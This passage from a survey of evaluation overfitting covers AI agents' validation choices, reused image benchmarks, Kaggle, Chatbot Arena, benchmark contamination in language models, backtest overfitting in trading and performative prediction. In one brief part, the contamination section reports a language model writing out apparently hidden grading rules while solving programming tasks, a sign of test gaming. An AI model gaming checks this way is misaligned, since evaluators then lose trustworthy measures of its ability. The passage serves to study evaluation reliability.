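With fixed validation, agents continued to improve between 24 and 72 hours. Choosing the final model by the scores that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it by scores on the untouched examples. If the agents had overfitted the search scores much, the untouched examples should have worked clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier decline to inconsistent evaluation, but caution that true overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

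*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) found a similar pattern. When an agent made many independent attempts, choosing among them by its own validation scores instead of test scores lowered the result by 6.8 percentile points. When it worked in one continuous session, the loss was only 1.9 points, presumably because it used the same validation code throughout, which made its scores comparable. In a separate test on 14 tasks, the loss was 2.8 points for a single agent and 9.7 for three agents that worked in parallel and exchanged messages.

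When each attempt has its own validation procedure, picking the highest score favours the most lenient procedure as well as the best model. A larger validation set would reduce the effect of luck on each score but would not make a lenient procedure stricter.

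## What the record of reused benchmarks shows

Researchers have tuned models against the same public test sets for years, but this has rarely inflated the scores much compared with performance on new data from the same source. Scores often fall much further on new data that differ only slightly from the old. Language models have introduced problems that have little to do with reuse, such as test answers in the training data.

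In a 2023 blog post, Recht distinguished three things called overfitting. *Statistical* overfitting is the random error of a finite test set. *Adaptive* overfitting comes from consulting the test set too often. *Contextual* overfitting occurs when new data differ from the data used to build the model. The first two are estimation errors, which a large fresh sample from the same source would expose. Contextual overfitting is closer to misspecification error, because even a perfect estimate for the old source measures the wrong quantity if the new source is what matters.

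### New test sets for old benchmarks

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade. The team drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, producing test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

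"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (Recht et al., 2019) tested existing image classifiers on new test sets built to closely match the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ones. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
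| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Let $L_S$ be a model's loss on the old test set and $L_{\mathcal D}$ its expected loss on the source of that set, with $S'$ and $\mathcal D'$ for the new ones. Then

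$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal D})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal D} - L_{\mathcal D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

With 10,000 new images, the sampling term is almost certainly below 2 points. Separating the other two terms requires results from many models. Later models were developed when more earlier scores were known, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated their scores the most. Their gains on the old images would then have shrunk on the new ones, and a line of new accuracy against old accuracy would have had a slope below 1. The actual slopes were 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, so each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones.

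Part of this slope comes from the scale, because a model near 100% has little room to fall. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and accuracy is the cumulative normal function $\Phi$ of a scaled difference between skill and average difficulty. On the scale of $\Phi^{-1}$, the best CIFAR-10 network and the random features both dropped by about 0.45. The CIFAR-10 results therefore look like a uniform increase in difficulty. They don't show that later models cope better with harder images, or the widening gap that adaptive overfitting should produce. On ImageNet the best network dropped slightly more than AlexNet on this scale (0.36 against 0.31), so a little adaptive overfitting is possible there.

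Recht and colleagues concede that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would not affect the slope. Results from older models make this unlikely. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) notes that methods that predate ImageNet had a comparable drop in accuracy. It also argues that AlexNet's developers may have designed it without using the 2012 test data, and AlexNet's accuracy fell by 12.5 points.

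The distribution term is therefore the most likely explanation. Recht and colleagues showed paid workers candidate images for each category and recorded how many workers selected each one. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test set to see how much the choice of images matters.

| Images in the test set | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy |
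| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between versions, about as much as it varied among all the networks since AlexNet. The original images had a selection rate of 71%, so the matched set should have been about as easy, and the selection rate alone doesn't explain the drop. It is also unclear whether the new images are harder in general, since people did about equally well on the old and new images in a small test on CIFAR-10.

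### Competitions with a hidden second score

Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner comparison, because the host usually splits a single set of test examples at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout, but the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al.) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

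In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was under 2 points and about as likely to favour the private score as the public one. Five had larger gaps, all with an obvious explanation other than overfitting. In one, the host had not split the data randomly. Three had a public or private set of only 90 to 209 examples, and one had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. In the four competitions with the most submissions (as many as 35,000), even the top 10% of submissions had public scores within about 1 point of their private scores.

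Roelofs and colleagues did find some signs of mild overfitting. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, which were made with the least feedback. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

Kaggle's rules may also have limited overfitting. Kaggle awards prizes only for private scores, so contestants have a reason not to exploit the public ones, while a researcher who wants to publish a record on a public benchmark has no such reason. The competitions are therefore better evidence about accidental overfitting than about what happens when people pursue a score for its own sake.

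### Why reuse did so little damage

In theory, a deliberate attack can inflate a score by about $\sqrt{k/n}$ with $k$ queries on $n$ examples, which would have ruined these test sets long ago. One explanation for why this hasn't happened is that researchers respond only to clear improvements, as in Blum and Hardt's Ladder, although this offers less protection on benchmarks with several criteria. Researchers have proposed at least four other explanations.

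Many models make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes were independent. Chance moves similar models' scores mostly together, so it has less effect on which model scores highest. For two equally accurate models and 50,000 images, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.28 points at 62% agreement and 0.17 at 85%. The usual bound allows about 257,000 models before the risk that any score is off by more than 1 point reaches 5%, and similarity raises that number about fourfold. This calculation assumes that the models are fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove a bound for adaptive testing, but it requires that all the models a researcher *might* have tried resemble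 a limited number of others, which is hard to check.

Having more classes also makes a test set harder to overfit. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with $n$ test examples, $m$ equally likely classes and a small enough number of queries $k$, no attack can inflate a score by much more than $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$. The same inflation therefore takes at least about $m$ times as many queries as with two classes. An attacker who already has a good model can avoid much of this difficulty by considering only the two likeliest labels for each image. Even so, Feldman and colleagues' best attack on ImageNet inflated accuracy by only about 3 points with 5,000 queries. Since a deliberate attack gained so little, accidental overfitting is unlikely to have caused an 11-point drop. But the number of classes can't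 fully explain why reused benchmarks show so little overfitting, because Roelofs and colleagues also found little in 40 competitions scored by AUC, a measure normally used for two classes.

Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, looked instead at how researchers use what they learn. Suppose the influence of each past result shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ every round. With a suitable method of answering queries, the error after $t$ rounds is then at most about

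$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log t}{n}}, \qquad K = \frac{\log(1/(1-\lambda))}{\log(1/\lambda)}.$$

$K$ is 1 for $\lambda = 0.5$, about 22 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 460 for $\lambda = 0.99$, but for any fixed $\lambda$ the error grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They prove a similar result for analysts who rely mainly on their earliest results. Arora and Zhang call the short-memory hypothesis interesting but ultimately untestable. It is also hard to reconcile with their observation that new models inherit designs and code from older ones, and so inherit some information about the test set.

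Their own explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. They imagine a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was created and has been asleep since. The referee would recognize a standard older technique by name but would need a full explanation of anything newer. If a description of $b$ bits lets this referee reproduce a model's performance, the model's score can exceed its true performance by at most about a constant times $\sqrt{b/n}$. The reasoning is the same as for the short summaries in Bertran and colleagues' experiments.

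Arora and Zhang estimated that ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet network, takes 426 to 1,032 bits to describe, depending on how they count. Its test error was 4.49%, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five guesses. This puts the upper limit on its true error at 7.4% to 9.5%, so reuse could have hidden up to 5 points of error. On the new ImageNet test set, accuracy by the same measure fell by 8.2 points for the average model, so reuse is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

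These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect that several apply at once. None of them guarantees protection against someone who deliberately tries to exploit a test set.

### Language models and public leaderboards

Developers of language models can raise a benchmark score in several ways that are easy to confuse with adaptive reuse.

| Practice | Why the score rises | What would expose it |
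| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive reuse | Earlier scores guide the design towards accidents of the test set | Fresh examples from the same source |
| Selective reporting | The developer publishes the luckiest of many scores | A new measurement of the published model |
| Contamination | The training data contain the test examples | Fresh examples from the same source |
| Training for the benchmark | The model improves on this kind of question only | A different kind of test |

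Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by showing users two anonymous responses and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

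To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference. If 27 equally good versions had independent errors of this size, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but part of that gap may be because voters really preferred one version.

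Singh and colleagues also tested training for the benchmark by fine-tuning a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Most of this gain would probably hold on new Arena prompts, so the improvement is real by the leaderboard's standard, but that standard may not be the right one.

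### Test answers in the training data

Adaptive reuse reveals a test set slowly, through scores, so adding noise to the scores or publishing fewer of them can limit what it reveals. Neither measure protects against contamination, which exposes whole questions and answers at once.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of contamination in some public base models (models not yet trained as assistants). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. One reproduced a typo from the original. The researchers counted an example as leaked only if the question and reference answer both matched, ignoring capitals and spacing. They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every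 leaked example wrong.

| Base model | Leaked from HumanEval (programming) | Leaked from OpenBookQA (science) | Original average | Average with leaked examples marked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96% | 85% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 74% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjusted score doesn't estimate ability, however, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. The test also misses examples that a model trained on but can't reproduce word for word. The results show that the original ranking is unreliable but don't establish the correct one.

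Even slight exposure to test data can matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studied small models trained on web text with copies of a mathematics test mixed in. A single copy was enough to push the loss on the test below the estimated limit of what clean data and unlimited computing power could achieve. Further training on fresh data weakened the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current models.

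Researchers can also look for these problems by testing models on altered copies of old tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares success rates on 89 programming tasks with those on versions that have different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. As with ImageNet, the new versions may simply be harder, and the comparison includes no older models that could rule this out. A different set of tasks provides stronger evidence. Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote out what appeared to be hidden grading rules while solving 9 of those 63 tasks, whereas its predecessor did so on only one.

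### What optimists and critics conclude

Moritz Hardt gives the optimistic reading in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems about his book on the science of benchmarks. By the standards of statistics, he writes, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Accuracy figures don't carry over from one data set to another, but model rankings do. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it, the ranking was the same. On this view, benchmarks are useful for ranking models, not for the scores themselves. Roelofs and colleagues go further and question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes research more reliable.

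This is evidence against the strong version of Goodhart's law, at least for image classification. Years of competition raised benchmark scores, the proxy, and performance on new images rose too. The proxy error was large, but it was about as large for models that nobody had tuned on the benchmark, so optimization didn't create it.

Critics point to the size of that error. If an equally careful choice of photographs can move accuracy by 14 points, a claim that a model matches human vision means little unless the images are described precisely. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the conditions such claims must meet. Reusing a benchmark threatens only one of them, that the test examples be independent of the model. A claim about image classification in general also requires that the benchmark represent that task well and agree with other reasonable tests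 of it. Someone who chooses a weather forecasting model by its score must also assume that the score reflects the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts. A larger or fresher sample from the same source can't establish any of these further conditions.

The evidence supports the optimists on rankings and the critics on scores, but the case for trusting rankings is weaker for language models. Hardt points out that developers now train these models on different and largely unknown data, so a worse model may rank higher because its training data included more questions like those in the benchmark. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. This would not solve the problem of combining many tasks into one ranking, where adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones.

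## What the record of backtested trading strategies shows

Historical market prices are much easier to overfit than image benchmarks, which have remained useful despite years of reuse. Trying a few dozen strategies on five years of prices can produce one that looks good but is worthless. Even so, many published patterns in stock returns have persisted in later data, though with lower returns.

### Searching a fixed history

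A backtest simulates how a trading rule would have performed on past prices. One popular rule is to own a share whenever its average price over the last few days is higher than its average over a longer period. A researcher can backtest many pairs of periods and keep the best. The true objective is future profit at an acceptable risk, and the proxy is performance on the one history that happened.

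The usual score is the Sharpe ratio. If a strategy's returns above those of a safe asset have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ per period, and there are $q$ periods in a year, its annual Sharpe ratio is

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}.$$

A strategy that earns 5% a year more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that measured Sharpe ratios are noisy. For a worthless strategy, the ratio measured over $y$ years has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$, or 0.45 for five years. Recording returns daily instead of monthly doesn't reduce this noise, because it doesn't change the total gain over the five years.

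### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose a researcher backtests $N$ independent strategies whose true Sharpe ratios are all zero. Each measured ratio, multiplied by $\sqrt y$, is roughly a standard normal variable, so the chance that all of them fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^N$. Now define $z$ by $1-\Phi(x) = e^{-z}/N$. For large $N$,

$$\Phi(x)^N = \left(1-\frac{e^{-z}}{N}\right)^N \approx e^{-e^{-z}}.$$

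This is the Gumbel distribution, and its mean is Euler's constant, $\gamma \approx 0.577$. The value $z=0$ corresponds to $x = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$, and $z=1$ to $x = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/(eN))$. Since $x$ is nearly linear in $z$ over the range that matters, its mean lies a fraction $\gamma$ of the way between these two points:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best SR}] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt y}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1{eN}\right)\right].$$

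The result is always below $\sqrt{2\ln N/y}$, the general bound for the best of $N$.

| Independent trials | Expected best, 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years | Years needed to lower it to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 23.7 |

With five years of data, then, the best of 45 worthless strategies can be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1. Bailey and colleagues overstate this when they write that going beyond 45 trials makes such a result almost guaranteed. The chance that at least one of 45 worthless strategies reaches 1 is about 44%, and raising it to 95% takes around 235 trials.

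Real trials are rarely independent. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule by varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that did not account for the search gave a less than 1% probability that its true ratio was below zero. The formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent trials and about 1.27 for 100. Many of the combinations hold nearly the same positions, so they amount to far fewer than 8,800 independent trials.

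### Correcting for the number of trials

Four corrections try to account for the size of the search, and each requires different records.

| Correction | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Reality check | The returns of every strategy tried, over the same dates |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | The number of independent trials and the variance of their Sharpe ratios |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | The returns of every strategy tried, over the same dates |
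| Higher significance threshold | The number of tests, including those nobody published |

The econometrician Halbert White proposed the reality check in 2000. It estimates how often the best of a set of worthless strategies would do as well as the actual winner:

1. Calculate each strategy's average return above a benchmark, such as holding cash, and record the highest.
2. Create an artificial history by drawing blocks of dates at random from the real one, using the same dates for every strategy.
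3. Subtract each strategy's real average from its artificial one, so that no strategy has a true advantage, and record the highest difference.
4. Repeat many times. The share of artificial maximums that reach the real one is the p-value.

Using the same dates for every strategy preserves the correlations between them, so 45 near-copies of one rule count as little more than a single trial. With 45 independent strategies and five years of data, the best one needs a Sharpe ratio of about 1.36 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.74 for a single strategy chosen in advance.

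Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, start instead from the expected maximum. Let $\widehat{\mathrm{SR}}$ be the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, $T$ the number of returns, and $g_3$ and $g_4$ their skewness and kurtosis. The deflated Sharpe ratio is

$$\mathrm{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{\mathrm{SR}}-\mathrm{SR}_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\widehat{\mathrm{SR}}+\tfrac{g_4-1}{4}\widehat{\mathrm{SR}}^2}}\right).$$

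The threshold $\mathrm{SR}_0$ is the bracketed expression in the expected-maximum formula, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a notebook with code, plots how the expected maximum rises with this standard deviation and the number of trials. The denominator lowers the result for strategies that make small, steady gains and occasional large losses, since their Sharpe ratios are less reliable.

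Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of normally distributed daily returns. If it was the only strategy tried, the probability assigned to real skill is 99.96%. The deflated figure is 87% if it was the best of 45 independent trials, and 54% if it was the best of 1,000. At 87%, the strategy would fail the usual 95% standard, but it would pass the reality check because the best of 45 worthless strategies reaches 1.5 only about 1.8% of the time. The two methods give different results because the deflated ratio is calculated as if $\mathrm{SR}_0$ were the true Sharpe ratio of a single strategy, and one strategy's measured ratio varies more than the maximum of 45 does.

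Bailey, Borwein and colleagues ask in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014) whether choosing a strategy by backtest does better than picking a typical one from the same set. They divide the history into an even number of blocks, usually 16, and group the blocks into two equal halves in every possible way, which gives 12,870 splits for 16 blocks. For each split, they find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in one half and check its rank in the other. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which this strategy ranks below the median in the other half.

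Bailey and colleagues estimated a 55% probability of overfitting for the best monthly rule on random prices, close to the 50% expected if the backtest carried no information. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best rule's Sharpe ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.54, but the estimated probability of overfitting fell to 13%. The course notes *Backtesting and Validation* apply the cutoff that Bailey and colleagues propose, which rejects any strategy with an estimate above 5%.

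A researcher can lower the estimated probability of overfitting by leaving out failed trials or by adding strategies that are sure to fail. The estimate can also be high when all the strategies are good but perform about equally well. When a search uses earlier results to choose the next strategy, Bailey and colleagues advise entering only the final one, but the search has already tuned that strategy on the whole history, including the half that later serves as the test. They also warn against using the estimate to choose strategies, and quote Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law to explain why.

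The simplest correction is a higher threshold for the t-ratio, an average return divided by its standard error. For a strategy, this is approximately the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years of data. Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu, in *Backtesting*, consider a researcher who tries 100 variables to explain some data. If all 100 are useless, about five will pass the usual threshold of 2.0 by chance. Dividing the 5% error rate by 100, known as the Bonferroni correction, raises the threshold to about 3.5. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) applied this reasoning to the hundreds of published "factors", which are characteristics of companies or markets said to predict returns, and recommended a threshold of 3.0 for new ones. With five years of data, that requires a Sharpe ratio of 1.34. Nobody knows how many tests a whole research field has run, so any threshold for the field depends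 on an estimate of how many failures went unpublished.

None of these corrections detects misspecification errors, such as ignoring trading costs or using information that was not available at the time.

### When a better backtest predicts a worse result

Overfitting a backtest need not make future returns negative. Bailey and colleagues simulated sets of random strategies with no real advantage and chose from each set the one with the best Sharpe ratio in the first half of its history. The chosen strategies had an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 in the first half and about zero in the second, so an investor would have done no better or worse by picking a strategy at random.

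Bailey and colleagues then shifted each series so that every strategy had the same average return over the whole history. A strategy with a better first half now had to have a worse second half, and the strategies that won in the first half lost money in the second. The same happened when a strategy's cumulative profit tended to return to a long-run level, with half of any deviation disappearing in about 138 periods, because selection then favours strategies at a temporary peak. They conclude that when advisers don't control for overfitting, a good backtest is a sign of negative future results.

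These simulations show what happens if profits reverse, but not how often they do. Shifting the averages makes a reversal mathematically certain, which also explains why the estimated probability of overfitting was close to 100% in one test case, where all 100 strategies had a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the full history.

Even without reversals, an inflated score can lead to harmful decisions. Bailey and colleagues suspect that most impressive backtests combine some real insight with some overfitting, and that investors who believe them borrow too much. Suppose a backtest doubles a strategy's apparent average return, so that its Sharpe ratio appears to be 1.0 when it is really 0.5. An investor who borrows to maximize long-run growth will take a position twice the ideal size. In the standard model of continuous trading, this reduces the growth rate to that of the safe asset, even though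 the investor is taking a great deal of risk.

### What happened to 888 strategies

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, compared backtests with later performance for 888 strategies developed on Quantopian, an online trading platform. Each strategy had at least six months of data from after its development. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtest and later results was larger for strategies that developers had backtested more often.

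The 2.5% figure alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because the later results were very noisy. Over six months, a Sharpe ratio varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. The link with the number of backtests is stronger evidence, since noise in the later results wouldn't produce it. But it is only a correlation, and people may run more backtests on strategies that are complicated or unpromising.

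### What happened to 97 published predictors

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff studied 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic papers. For most predictors, they ranked stocks by a characteristic such as company size or recent returns, then simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They compared three periods for each predictor.

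| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original study's data | 323 months | 0.58% | |
| After those data end, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.26% | 58% |

The estimated declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from the declines in the raw averages, which are 31% and 55%.

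The middle period lets us separate luck from the effect of publication. If the original result was partly luck, returns should fall as soon as new data come in, whether or not anyone has read the paper. Traders who learn of a predictor can reduce its returns by buying the same stocks, but most learn of it only after publication. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper bound on the statistical bias, since some traders probably saw the work early. The remaining 32 percentage points are a lower bound on the effect of publication.

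Returns in the first 12 months after the original data ended were about the same as before, which suggests that the bias may be well below 26%. Any returns due to luck should have disappeared immediately, whereas traders need time to find a paper. But one year of returns is noisy, and McLean and Pontiff urge caution about such short periods.

A general decline in such returns, perhaps from cheaper trading, could also produce the pattern. But when McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor only with others in the same month, the declines were still 31% and 53%, so a shared trend doesn't explain them. Other evidence suggests that traders responded. After publication, trading in the affected stocks increased, as did bets against those with low predicted returns. A published predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors. Predictors' returns remained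 higher where the stocks were expensive or risky to trade.

On average, the predictors still earned positive returns after publication, and a predictor that had done well over the previous month or year tended to do better in the next month. These results are also evidence against the claim that a good backtest predicts losses.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) defend the published research more broadly in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* They found that most published factors replicate and that most also work in new data from 93 countries. Their statistical model estimates all the factors together, so evidence for one factor also supports others like it. Testing many related factors can therefore strengthen the evidence for each, whereas a correction based only on the number of tests always weakens it. When McLean and Pontiff reconstructed their 97 predictors, 85 had a t-ratio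 above 1.5 on the original data, which is consistent with most factors replicating, though 1.5 is a lenient standard. A decline on later data also doesn't mean that a factor is false, since selection inflates the scores of real factors too.

These findings are compatible with the calculation for 45 worthless strategies. The published predictors averaged 27 years of data and a t-ratio of 3.55, while the calculation is for five years of data and a t-ratio of about 2.2. The calculation shows how easily a search can turn up a worthless strategy that looks good, but not what share of published results came from such a search.

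### Why prices are easier to overfit than photographs

The most important difference between ImageNet and backtests is the strength of the signal. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 26 percentage points between AlexNet and the best network that Recht and colleagues tested, which is more than 100 times the random error of a test with 50,000 images. When a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is tested on five years of data, its advantage is only about as large as the random error. It would take 36 years of data for the advantage to be three times the random error, a t-ratio of 3.

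Researchers also can't collect more past prices. Recht and colleagues could build a new ImageNet test set from the original source, but the only fresh data for a trading strategy are future prices, which arrive slowly and may follow different patterns. A holdout of recent prices is a poor substitute because, as Bailey and colleagues point out, researchers usually know how markets behaved in that period and may design strategies to suit it, even unintentionally. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who announced a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the next six months of data. This prevents peeking, but a worthless strategy still has about an even chance of making money over six months, and one with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 24% chance of losing money.

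A computer can also backtest many strategies quickly, and seven yes-or-no settings are enough to define 128 of them. Training 128 large image classifiers takes far more computation, and many of them would make the same mistakes.

Finally, failures are easy to hide. Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud in which an adviser tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall. Each month the adviser drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and splits the remaining list again. If the list starts with 10,240 people, 10 will be left after ten months, and each will have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. A researcher who reports only the best backtest gives investors the same kind of evidence, perhaps in good faith. Kaggle, by contrast, records every submission to a competition.

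Language models that write and test trading strategies would make it harder to count trials and to keep a clean holdout. They can generate trials faster than people can, and the text they were trained on may describe how markets moved during the test period. Logging every backtest would help with the count, but the only clean holdout would be prices from after the model's training data end, which may cover just a few months for a new model.

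## Agents that change the data they are judged on

The returns of published stock predictors fell partly because traders acted on them, so publishing a rule changed the data later used to test it. The bounds on overfitting don't cover this case because they assume that the data used to judge a choice don't depend on the choice, or depend on it only through reweighting, as when a policy makes some known responses more common without changing their value. The assumption can fail because people respond to a rule, because an agent's actions lead to situations missing from the data, or because an agent influences or recognizes the measurement.

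### People respond to the rule

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They replace the fixed data source with a *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on example $z$, a model can then be optimal or stable:

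$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

An optimal model has the lowest loss after people have responded to it. A stable model is the best fit to the data that result from people's responses to it, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A stable model may not be optimal, because people might respond differently to another model, which could then have a lower loss.

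In their example, a coin's chance of heads depends on a feature $x$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and on the prediction. The model predicts a chance of $\tfrac12+\theta x$, and the actual chance is $\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the self-fulfilling effect. With squared loss, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table uses $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$.

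| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted chance when $x=1$ | Actual chance | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to data without the self-fulfilling effect | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates because exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. A model can therefore have a low loss without being good for the people it describes. A bank that cared only about accurate forecasts could do well by charging doubtful applicants so much that almost all of them defaulted.

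Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced. Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which this process converges. Suppose the loss curves upward in $\theta$ at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the parameters or the data change. Suppose also that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$, measured by how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges to a single stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. In the coin example, a model that starts at $\theta = 0$ moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and converges to 0.25.

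If people respond more strongly, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least ½, and 1 when it predicts less. The predictions then alternate between 0 and 1 forever, like a navigation app that keeps sending every driver to the road that was empty the day before. More data wouldn't help, because each model already fits the previous round's data perfectly.

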